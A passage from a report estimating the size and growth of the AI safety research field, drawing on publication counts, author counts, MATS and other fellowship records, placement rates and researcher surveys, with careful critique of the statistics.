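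Silva and Oduro checked how their own screening had classed 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. They had classed only 27% as safety, and the rest as reliability (31%), general machine learning (32%) or ethics (10%). Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and model verification, which Silva and Oduro count as reliability. Some of the general machine learning papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, for example to describe cautious learning methods. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so they disagree mostly about safety.

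The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, has the broadest count. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness, explanation and bias as well as alignment, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a US organisation, which it says are 21% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 56,000, some 26 times the number of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found over six years. The definition explains only part of the difference, because ETO searches journals and preprints as well as conferences.

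ETO's total is also an estimate. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to develop a classifier. Other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. In tests, 73% of the articles that the classifier marked as safety were about safety, and it found 80% of all the safety articles. If the same rates held for the whole collection, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel and the true total would be about 8% lower than ETO's, although more than a quarter of the articles ETO counted would not be about safety.

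### Countries

The ETO data include a breakdown by country. These are the five countries with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024, with ETO's growth figures converted into yearly rates:

| Country | Articles | Share of all safety articles | Growth per year | Share of highly cited safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 11% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 36% | 16% |
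| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 19% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 17% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 74% | 2% |

The United States leads in both total articles and highly cited articles, and its lead is larger among the highly cited ones. China's output grew over three times as fast as that of the United States, and India's grew even faster, though from a low base. The figures for China are probably too low, because ETO counts only articles in English and its sources lack many Chinese journals. An article with authors in two countries counts for both, and some articles have no known country.

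The countries in the table are those of employers and universities, so an Indian doctoral student at Stanford adds to the American total. The table can't show where researchers grew up or took their first degrees.

Older versions of the data don't compare well with this one. In an earlier release, ETO reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with US authors on 30% of them. The fall from 30% to 21% doesn't necessarily show American decline, because ETO has since corrected millions of affiliations and dropped one of its sources, which removed about 7% of publications, as ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains. The corrections lowered some countries' counts even where the research had not changed.

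The earlier release also reported that safety articles grew 312% over five years, or about 33% a year, and made up about 2% of all AI research. This broad literature grew much more slowly than the narrower set of safety papers at the conferences. Robustness and explanation were already large subjects before 2020, so they had less room for rapid growth. ETO's data ends in 2024 and therefore leaves out the year with more than half of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count.

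### From papers to people

Most AI papers have several authors, and many authors write more than one paper. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, handle this by splitting each paper equally among its authors, so that someone on a four-person paper gets a quarter of a paper. The total then obeys a simple equation:

papers = number of authors × average output per author

Growth in the number of papers doesn't necessarily mean that more people are writing them. Suppose 320 people write a field's 100 papers one year, and the field publishes 200 the next. The second year's papers could be the work of 640 people writing at the same rate, or of the same 320 people writing twice as much.

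Li and colleagues found that nearly all the growth in papers across computer science since 2010 came from an increase in the number of authors. In AI-related subjects on the preprint site arXiv, growth in authors accounted for 103% of growth in papers, which means that average output per author fell slightly. The pattern continued after 2022, when AI writing tools spread. If safety research follows the same pattern, the number of safety authors has grown about as fast as the number of safety papers.

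Growth in the number of authors can overstate growth in the number of researchers. Li and colleagues found that most people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv had already published elsewhere, and that many earlier authors had stopped posting there. A first safety paper is even weaker evidence of a new career, since an established professor can write one while still working in another field.

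An author count therefore needs a rule for matching names to people, because two researchers called Wei Zhang may appear as one person, while a researcher who sometimes uses a middle initial may appear as two. Li and colleagues used identifier codes and publication histories to link records. A count also needs a time window, because a total over six years includes people who left in the second year. It needs a minimum number of papers, to separate regular contributors from people who helped once. Finally, it needs a measure of how much of each author's work is on safety, to convert authors into full-time equivalents.

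Roytburg and Miller have published a count of this kind. Their 6,442 safety and ethics papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 16,126 (78%) appeared only once. They labelled authors by the terms in their papers, so a "pure" safety author is one whose papers contained safety terms and no ethics terms. Depending on the rules, the same data give very different numbers of safety authors:

| Rule | Authors |
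|---|---|
| At least one safety term in any paper | 13,426 |
| Safety terms only | 9,634 |
| At least one safety term, two or more papers | 3,561 |
| Safety terms only, two or more papers | 1,233 |

The largest figure is eleven times the smallest. The smallest is twice McAleese's count of about 600 technical FTEs, but it covers six years, uses the broad definition and includes people who work mostly on other things. The smallest figure also undercounts newcomers, because someone whose first safety paper appeared in 2025 has had little time to write a second.

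Nobody seems to have made the same count under Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, but a rough estimate is possible. Roytburg and Miller found 3.2 different authors per paper, and 22% of authors had at least two papers. At those rates, the 2,182 narrower safety papers would have about 7,000 authors, about 1,500 of them with two or more papers. Both estimates assume that the rates for safety papers match those for the mixed collection, which also contains ethics research.

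Counting Google Scholar profiles, as McAleese did for "AI governance", avoids the problem of matching names because researchers create their own profiles. But a profile stays up after its owner moves to another subject, so the count can keep rising even if people are leaving the field.

### Who the safety authors are

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to find out whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83% of the links joined authors of the same type. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They concluded that the two groups form separate communities.

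The separation is probably weaker than the 83% implies. Labels come from papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together automatically get the same one. The shuffled labels used for comparison lack this effect, which makes the real network look more divided. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but they lay on 53% even when the labels were random, so most of the two communities' apparent reliance on a few people is a general feature of co-authorship.

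Counting only authors who use safety terms but no ethics terms would exclude most of those who publish repeatedly on safety. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) used both safety and ethics terms, though some may have used a single ethics term in passing.

Most people who write safety papers also seem to work outside the organisations on the staff lists. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in five of nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The number of papers with a link grew by about 63% a year and the number without one by about 113%, though both rates start from a handful of papers. The paper estimates that its search missed around 10% of organisational affiliations, far too few to change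 the result.

This supports the objection that McAleese counted people at safety organisations rather than people working on safety. But the outside authors may not all share the field's aims. The compilers had no measure of how relevant each paper was to extreme risks, and warn that some may have little to do with those risks.

### Changes of label and unpublished work

Some researchers became safety authors without changing direction much. Silva and Oduro classify research on how attackers can fool image classifiers as reliability, but count the same kind of research on language models as safety. A university group that studied such attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on language models in 2025 would enter the safety count just by following the rest of AI research towards language models. Silva and Oduro also count interpretability work as safety if it gives general insight into how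 models work, whatever the researchers' motives. Papers on attacking or constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while theoretical work on the nature of intelligent agents, an older safety topic, fell from 18% to under 1%.

No study has measured how much of the growth comes from such changes. The broad definition reduces the problem, since the group in the example would count in both years, but it also includes much work that most safety organisations would regard as ordinary engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, the most common risk was noise and outliers in data.

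Counts of conference papers also miss much of the work that safety organisations do, because safety research often appears only as reports, preprints or posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities and two on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to. Yet *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 100 FTEs across just three evaluation organisations: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research.

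Company research is the hardest to count. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for generative AI papers from five companies and six US universities. They found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, so they collected them from the company's website. Their final set had 1,178 safety and reliability papers, 383 of them from the companies. The total fell by about two-fifths when they credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, because many papers have authors from several institutions. They add that companies increasingly keep their findings internal, where no search can count them.

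Newcomers may publish under an organisation's name without being on its staff. In the 2026 forum count, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most safety papers, with 48 compared with 42 for Google DeepMind. The compilers credited fellowships even when only a paper's acknowledgements mentioned them, which favours MATS, but many of the people behind the MATS papers would not appear on any staff list.

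## Records of fellowships and courses

Training programmes hold records on people who are trying to get into AI safety, including many who never reach a staff list or publish a paper. A newcomer usually takes an introductory course, then joins a fellowship to do research under an experienced mentor, then looks for a job or a grant. Course records show who applied and who finished, and fellowship records also show how the programme chose among its applicants. Neither automatically shows who went on to get a job or a grant, so to find out where former participants work, a programme has to ask them or look them up.

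MATS, the fellowship behind many of the safety papers at recent conferences, grew out of an introductory course. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd recalls that the pilot had about five participants, all nominated from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. The organisation that ran that course is now BlueDot Impact, and Kidd still advises people to take one of its courses before applying to MATS.

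Many people skip a stage or repeat one. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 public profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, and only 12.4% listed another fellowship beforehand. Clay took this to mean that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the fellowship system. The true share is probably higher because, as Clay warns, people tend to leave less selective programmes off their profiles.

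### How MATS selects its fellows

MATS publishes more about its applicants than other programmes do. By January 2026 it had trained 446 fellows, not counting 200 to 300 people who had only taken training courses it helped to run. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks, and most then continue for another six to 12 months. Kidd said the latest programme had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who then applied to particular mentors.

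MATS (2026) published 31 unsigned analyses of its application records, generated on 10 May 2026, which give more detailed figures for the summer 2026 round. The counts are useful, but the commentary needs checking. For example, one analysis reports that the proportion of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table above that claim shows it falling from 44% to 35%.

Selection that summer had three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. The remaining applicants chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors ranked them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers, from which the last column here follows:

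| Stage | Applicants | Offers as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 6.3% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 15.7% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 66.7% |
| Received an offer | 126 | |

The acceptance rate was therefore 5.7% of all applicants, or 15.7% of those whose applications reached the mentors. Other fellowships divide the process differently, and some ask for a long test task at the start, which discourages casual applicants. As a result, a programme that accepts 3% is not necessarily harder to enter than one that accepts 6%.

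MATS's figures for its extension are similarly ambiguous. In autumn 2025 MATS reported that 75 of the 98 fellows (77%) in its latest programme were continuing. Its call for applications a year later said that more than 80% of those who apply for the extension receive it, while its homepage, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, says that "over 80% of fellows are accepted". If a tenth of fellows don't apply, an 80% acceptance rate means that 72% of the cohort continues.

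### What the 80% placement rate covers

MATS is best known for the claim that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety. Its own statements apply the figure to different groups:

| Source | Fellows to date | Share working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for applications, autumn 2025 | 450+ | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| MATS, call for applications, January 2026 | 446 | About 80% of alumni |
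| Kidd, interviewed in January 2026 | 446 | 80% of the 446 |
| MATS, call for applications, May 2026 | 527 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| MATS, call for applications, closing September 2026 | 631 | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 |
| MATS, homepage, 2026 | 631 | 75% of alumni |

Versions that state the cut-off date appear both before and after January 2026, so the versions without it most likely just dropped the qualification. Without the cut-off, 80 per cent of 446 people is 357 placements. The cut-off excludes the 98 fellows of summer 2025 and those of the previous winter, which leaves at most 348 people and 278 placements. The homepage has the same problem, because three-quarters is 473 people if it applies to all 631, but about 335 if it applies only to the roughly 446 who had graduated before 2026.

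A cut-off is reasonable, because recent fellows may still be in the extension or looking for work. But the fall from 80% to 75% suggests that the 2025 fellows were less likely to be in AI safety jobs when MATS checked. If they made up 40% of everyone who graduated before 2026, and the rate for older fellows was still 80%, the rate for 2025 fellows would be about 68%. That rate could rise as more of them finish the extension, or it could mean that jobs have become harder to find.

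MATS also counts some independent researchers. Kidd first described the 80% as having "permanent jobs in AI safety", then explained that some of them live on grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving. Including them is fair, since this report counts people in funded research posts as entrants, but MATS's surveys don't always separate funded research from unfunded.

In its 2024 survey of people from its first four programmes, MATS found that 78% were in alignment work. Of all respondents, 49% were "working/interning" on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Excluding the independent researchers lowers the placement rate to 49%, which still includes interns. The last of these programmes ended in summer 2023, when there were fewer organisations to work for, so independent research may be less common among later fellows.

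Only 72 of about 157 former fellows (46%) answered that survey, and about 56 of the 72 (78%) were in alignment work. The rate among all former fellows would be 36% if none of those who didn't answer were in alignment work, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from it, so the true rate was probably below 78%.

MATS recognised the problem and said it was separately researching where each former fellow worked, which is usually public. The later figures of 80% and 75% may come from this research, which would make them more reliable than the survey. But MATS doesn't explain in its calls for applications how it classified people or what it did about those it couldn't find.

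A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is less useful. Around a quarter of former fellows (123) responded. MATS says they skew towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper bound. In the breakdown by cohort, which covers 106 people, about 95% work at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models. The accompanying text gives the first figure as 50% to 80% or more. The 81% is also hard to reconcile with Clay's profiles, in which most of the alumni working in AI safety were at nonprofits. The table's categories probably contain an error.

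Results for smaller groups can look much worse than the headline figure. When MATS followed up people from its spring 2024 extension in December 2024, four of 18 (22%) were doing PhDs and three (17%) hadn't found work. The sample is small, but all 18 had got through both the original selection and the extension.

### Other programmes

Clay provides the main comparison between programmes, covering nine fellowships that include MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and the research fellowships ERA and Pivotal. He preliminarily estimated that about 80% of alumni across all nine were still working in AI safety, which would make the average fellowship's share the same as that of MATS.

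That result surprised several readers, and it deserves less weight than MATS's own figure. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged whether each person worked in AI safety. He told a reader who asked that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". His sample contains only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have moved to unrelated careers may well leave it out. MATS also accounts for 218 of the 647 profiles, so it makes up about a third of the group it is being compared with.

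He separately estimated that 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. If that's right, direct moves from fellowships into building more capable models are uncommon, though not negligible.

Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls mentored research programmes the most common way into a research role from outside the field. As of November 2026, the programmes varied a good deal in length and in what they paid:

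| Programme | Location | Length | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, plus housing or a housing allowance |
| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport and visas |
| ARENA | London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, accommodation and meals |

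ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches engineers the skills for alignment research, so it sits between the courses and the fellowships. Its full curriculum is free online, and people who work through it on their own don't appear in any record of participants.

According to a roadmap that Larkin cites, selective full-time programmes accept roughly 3% to 10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones such as SPAR accept closer to 20%. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or at least 32 people. Kidd remembered the rate as 2% and attributed it to Anthropic's name. Few of the other programmes publish comparable totals. Clay's profiles cover 118 alumni of GovAI, 84 of ERA and 67 of Pivotal across all the years these programmes have run, but this is only a rough guide to their size because he included only the alumni he could find.

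### The total for 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what was known about hiring and training in the field that spring, contains the only published estimate of the total number of people who finish a fellowship in a year. The estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The review also lists 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships, with participants in the "mid-hundreds" a year. It is unclear whether the first figure includes these participants.

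The estimate came from then unpublished research, so there is no list of programmes to check it against. MATS, often described as the largest programme, added 185 fellows between January and September 2026, going from 446 to 631, so at least nine-tenths of the 2,000 or more must have come from other programmes. Clay's nine fellowships, which include several of the best known, yielded only 647 profiles over all their years. A total above 2,000 for a single year is possible only if it includes many part-time, remote and recently founded programmes, whose participants may have done a few hours of research a week alongside a degree or a job.

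Applying the 80% placement rate to this total gives 1,600 to 2,000 people entering AI safety in one year. McAleese counted 1,100 FTEs in the whole field in September 2025. Even if he missed half the field, it would have had to almost double in a year with nobody leaving, and the growth rates discussed earlier are far lower. Some fellows will have joined university groups or company teams that McAleese didn't count, and some were already in the field. But the most likely explanation is that most programmes place a far smaller share of their participants than MATS does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes a similar view, that the average for all late-stage fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

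How many people fellowships accept also depends on more than money. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though some receive thousands of applications. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't always mean that a programme is full.

### Applications and the growth of the field

Applications to MATS and BlueDot seem to be growing faster than the field. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, wrote that applications to MATS were increasing by 70% a year, and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two days later he added that applications to BlueDot were growing by a factor of 4.7 a year, citing Josh Landes. In January 2026 he put annual growth in MATS applications at a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, "depending upon how you slice it", and compared this with growth of about 25% a year for the field, citing McAleese.

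Small differences in yearly growth add up quickly. After four years of applications growing by 70% and the field by 25%, the number of applicants per post would be 3.4 times as high:

1.7⁴ ÷ 1.25⁴ = 8.35 ÷ 2.44 = 3.4

The calculation treats the number of vacancies as proportional to the size of the field. That holds if the field keeps growing at the same rate and the same fraction of people leave each year. The calculation also treats MATS applicants as representative of everyone looking for a job in AI safety.

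The 70% is the less certain of the two rates. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists completed applications for five rounds:

| Programme | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Summer rounds attract more people than winter ones, so growth is best measured between rounds in the same season. Applications for the summer programme rose by 23% in the first year and 52% in the second, an average of 37%. Winter applications grew by 48%. Combined applications for each winter round and the following summer round grew by 50%. All of these figures are below Kidd's 70%, though Kidd may have counted unfinished applications or included earlier years, when the totals were smaller.

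The range for the field's own growth was also wide, from 17% to 52% a year. Trying the different rates shows how much the result depends on them:

| Yearly growth in applications | Field grows 17% a year | Field grows 25% a year | Field grows 52% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.9 times the applicants per post | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 70% | 4.5 times | 3.4 times | 1.6 times |

Competition increases in five of the six cases. In the sixth, where applications grow slowly and the field grows fast, posts become easier to find. The factor of 3.4 is best read as what would happen if Kidd's higher estimate held for four years.

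BlueDot's applications can't keep growing 4.7-fold a year for long. Four years at that rate would multiply them by almost 500, and Kidd himself said that it "can't go on". He gave no totals, so the increase could have been from 1,000 to 4,700 or from 10,000 to 47,000. The rate does suggest that interest is growing fastest at the earliest stage, where applying takes the least effort. Advertising also explains part of the increase. Kidd credited BlueDot's growth to its marketing and said that MATS had only just begun to advertise.

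Public concern about AI surged in September 2026, which may have brought in more applicants, but the timing of the application rounds makes this impossible to check so far. MATS closed its winter round on 6 September. According to Larkin, ERA closed on 13 September and LASR Labs on 20 September, so most of their applicants had probably started their applications before the surge or in its first days. GovAI's round for summer 2027 stayed open until 22 November and could give the first indication. A fair test would compare its applications with those from the same round a year earlier, since applications were already rising quickly.

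### People counted more than once

Many of the applications come from repeat applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied to MATS before. The five rounds in the table total 7,022 completed applications. If a quarter of the applicants in each round had applied before, about 5,300 people would have applied for the first time.

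Repeat applications inflate the growth rate only if they make up a rising share of the total. This is plausible, because each round adds to the number of rejected applicants who might apply again. MATS has published this share for only one round, so the size of the effect is unknown.

MATS mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, and returners made up 46% of everyone ranked. MATS attributes most of the difference to the early stages of selection and says that mentors don't view the two groups very differently. The figures don't really support this. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returners were ranked, nearly twice the 14.6% of first-timers. Returners may have improved since their first attempt, or weaker candidates may not have reapplied.

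People also apply to several programmes at once, as Kidd recommends, so acceptance rates make entry look harder than it is. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but together they have room for 200 people, a fifth of those who applied. No one has matched applicants across programmes, so the chance of getting into at least one is unknown. Adding up the application totals would exaggerate the number of people who want to enter the field, perhaps several times over.

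In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. 12.4% had done one before, 11.1% had done one after, and a few had done both. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows, which suggests that people use ERA more as a step towards another fellowship. Among technical programmes, the most common combinations were MATS and SPAR (13 people) and MATS and AI Safety Camp (nine).

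If each of the 139 had done one extra fellowship, the group would have filled 786 places, so counting places would overstate the number of people by about a fifth. The overlap would be smaller in a single year, because many people do their second fellowship in a later year. Across several years it would be larger than in Clay's data, because people leave some programmes off their profiles. One reader didn't see repeat fellowships as waste, since some people may need six months of training where others need three.

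Repeated fellowships also affect placement rates. Someone who goes from ERA to MATS to a job at a nonprofit is a success for both programmes but only one new worker, so adding up the programmes' reported placements would count that person twice.

### Fellows who would have entered anyway

The placement rate after a fellowship can include people who were already in the field when they started. MATS accepts people with experience of safety research, and Kidd says that fellows with previous research experience do much better on average. A doctoral student who already works on alignment, spends a summer at MATS and returns to the same PhD would count towards the 80%, although by the definition of an entrant they joined the field before the fellowship.

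In the 2024 survey, only 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, but 78% were in alignment work. So at least 24% were doing alignment work that they hadn't obtained through job interviews since the programme. Most of them were probably independent researchers, and others may have gone back to positions they already held.

It is harder to find out how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme. If 80 of 100 fellows find jobs in AI safety and 60 would have done so anyway, the fellowship has added 20 people to the field. If only 10 would have, it has added 70, with the same 80% placement rate.

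Kidd has written that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning that it mainly helps people enter the field sooner rather than persuading them to change careers. He gives as reasons that training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out and few mentors are available. On this view, MATS succeeds when someone reaches a job two years earlier than they otherwise would have, even though the eventual size of the field is the same. In a count of entrants per year, that person moves from a later year to an earlier one.

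Kidd also thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He argued that many rejected applicants were strong researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. Both points suggest that MATS makes a difference to the people it accepts. But if the rejected applicants are nearly as good, other people could have taken many of the fellows' later jobs, and the field would be no smaller without MATS. Kidd acknowledged that an independent analysis would be better than MATS's own.

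Former fellows' own accounts are the main evidence. In the 2024 survey, MATS asked those who had published research whether they would have done so without the programme, and 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened. Combining the two answers makes the effect look stronger, because "possibly" is a weak claim. Another 14% said MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six months. Among those who had passed a first round of job interviews, 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress.

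Some answers were less favourable. One person would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS but was unsure whether that was a good thing. Another said the experience had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Thirty percent of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already committed to the work, though they may instead have come for the mentors.

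When MATS asked in 2025 how the programme had helped, 32 people chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills could increase how much useful research the field can do, but a stronger CV or a reference may instead help one candidate win a job that another would otherwise have taken.

Fellowships can also create jobs when former fellows start organisations. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The best-known is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is quoted on MATS's homepage as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme, because the founders got to know and trust each other there. MATS's placement rate understates what the programme added in cases like this, because it leaves out Apollo employees who were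 never MATS fellows.

Clay couldn't determine what proportion of fellows would have entered the field anyway, which he says several people who run fellowships want to know. MATS could use its selection records to estimate this by comparing people who narrowly got a place with people who narrowly missed one, and seeing how many in each group were working in AI safety two years later. The two groups should be fairly similar, because chance plays a large part near the cut-off. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

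For MATS's summer 2026 round, the obvious groups to compare are the 126 people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. Some people on the waiting list will get into a later round or another fellowship, which would make MATS's effect look smaller than it is. The groups are also small. If about 70% of each ended up in the field, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 14 percentage points in either direction, so MATS would need to combine several rounds to detect anything but a large effect.

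## Surveys and profiles of entrants: disciplines, degrees and countries

The typical MATS fellow is several years past a first degree. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that the median fellow was 27. MATS takes nobody under 18, and Kidd recalled that the oldest fellow in the latest programme was between 55 and 60. About 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree and about 15% had a PhD, so roughly 65% had a bachelor's or master's as their highest degree. Someone who graduates at 22 and joins MATS at 27 graduated five years before entering, which matters when comparing a year's entrants with that year's graduates.

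### Degree levels

Figures for the degree levels of applicants, fellows and former fellows at MATS are hard to reconcile:

| Group | No college or no degree | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, summer 2025 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| Applicants, summer 2026 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% |
| Fellows, according to Kidd in January 2026 | 20% | 65% with master's | see bachelor's | 15% |
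| Former fellows, surveyed in 2024 | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The degree categories probably don't mean the same thing in every row of the table. MATS calls its lowest category "no college", so its application records probably count undergraduates under "bachelor's". Otherwise, MATS would have accepted about 20 of its 29 applicants without a degree, since 2% of the 1,454 applicants for summer 2025 is 29 people and a fifth of that programme's 98 fellows is about 20. "Doctoral" probably also includes people still working on a PhD, so the table can't show whether a finished PhD helps an applicant.

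The former fellows answered MATS's 2024 survey months or years after their programmes, so those who were undergraduates while taking part had probably graduated by then.

The share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2025–26. The reported share for summer 2026 is 8%, but the four levels for that round add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% in earlier rounds. If everyone in the missing quarter was at doctoral level, the share would be 33%. It could therefore have fallen steeply or kept rising, although MATS interprets the figures as a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials.

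### Disciplines

No fellowship seems to have published a full breakdown of its fellows by subject, so there are no reliable percentages for computer science, mathematics, physics, neuroscience, social science or law. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) is typical in describing the fellows as coming from "a variety of professional backgrounds and academic disciplines" without giving numbers.

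The closest substitute for data on applicants' disciplines is the kind of work they want to do. The 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 could choose more than one area: 76% chose empirical research, 31% theory, 20% policy and strategy, 17% technical governance and 13% computing infrastructure. Of the 126 who received offers, 107 had chosen empirical research and 17 had chosen policy and strategy. This suggests that the cohort has mainly technical training, but it doesn't show which disciplines they come from, since a physicist and a computer scientist could both choose empirical research.

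MATS gives engineering more weight than mathematics when it scores applicants for empirical research. Research skills make up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical score is for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics. Mathematics therefore counts for 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering for 28%.

MATS also adjusts the research score for relevance to the projects an applicant has chosen. It keeps the full score for directly relevant experience, but multiplies it by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.6 for distant experience. Suppose a neuroscientist scores 80 out of 100 on everything, but MATS considers the research distant:

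0.5 × 80 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80 = 64

A computer scientist with directly relevant experience who scores 65 on everything would rank just above the neuroscientist. The discount is reasonable if relevant experience predicts success, but it makes the mix of disciplines among fellows depend partly on the scoring formula.

MATS has since widened its range of subjects. Its call for winter 2027 lists seven tracks, including systems security, biosecurity and founding organisations. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, but only applicants to the empirical track may also have to take a coding assessment, which lasts three to five hours.

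Outside the fellowships, nobody has counted researchers' disciplines, so the only evidence is impressions. In a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company, some alignment researchers wanted more people from cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field, which fits the MATS figures.

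### Surveys of people in the field

AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers is the largest recent one aimed specifically at that group. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, people in that second survey had to spend more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. AE Studio excluded people in technical alignment from it, so it isn't a sample of AI safety workers.

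Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, which fits the median age at MATS, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. Around 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, and about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

The proportion of women at MATS is much higher than in AE Studio's sample. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* shows that women were 24% of the applicants who gave their gender in winter 2024–25 and 31% in summer 2026. Of the 107 people in the summer 2026 group whom mentors considered good enough, 30 were women. The difference may arise because newcomers differ from established researchers, but AE Studio's sample may also have been unusual.

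AE Studio recruited through posts on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents most often chose to give the money to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme whose funding was in doubt. One respondent had heard about the survey from the camp and took part largely for the donation. Another reader thought the sample would lean towards junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that the respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and that 18% helped to lead an organisation. The list of employers doesn't show how many people the survey missed at each.

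Two other surveys are less useful for describing the workforce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) approached people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in machine learning or at least one accepted paper. The respondents included safety researchers, other AI researchers and engineers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines, among others, an older survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support. That survey reached people interested in the field, and one of its organisers estimated that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

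| Survey | Year | Group | Recruitment | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2024 | Former fellows | Alumni of the first four programmes | 72 | 46% |
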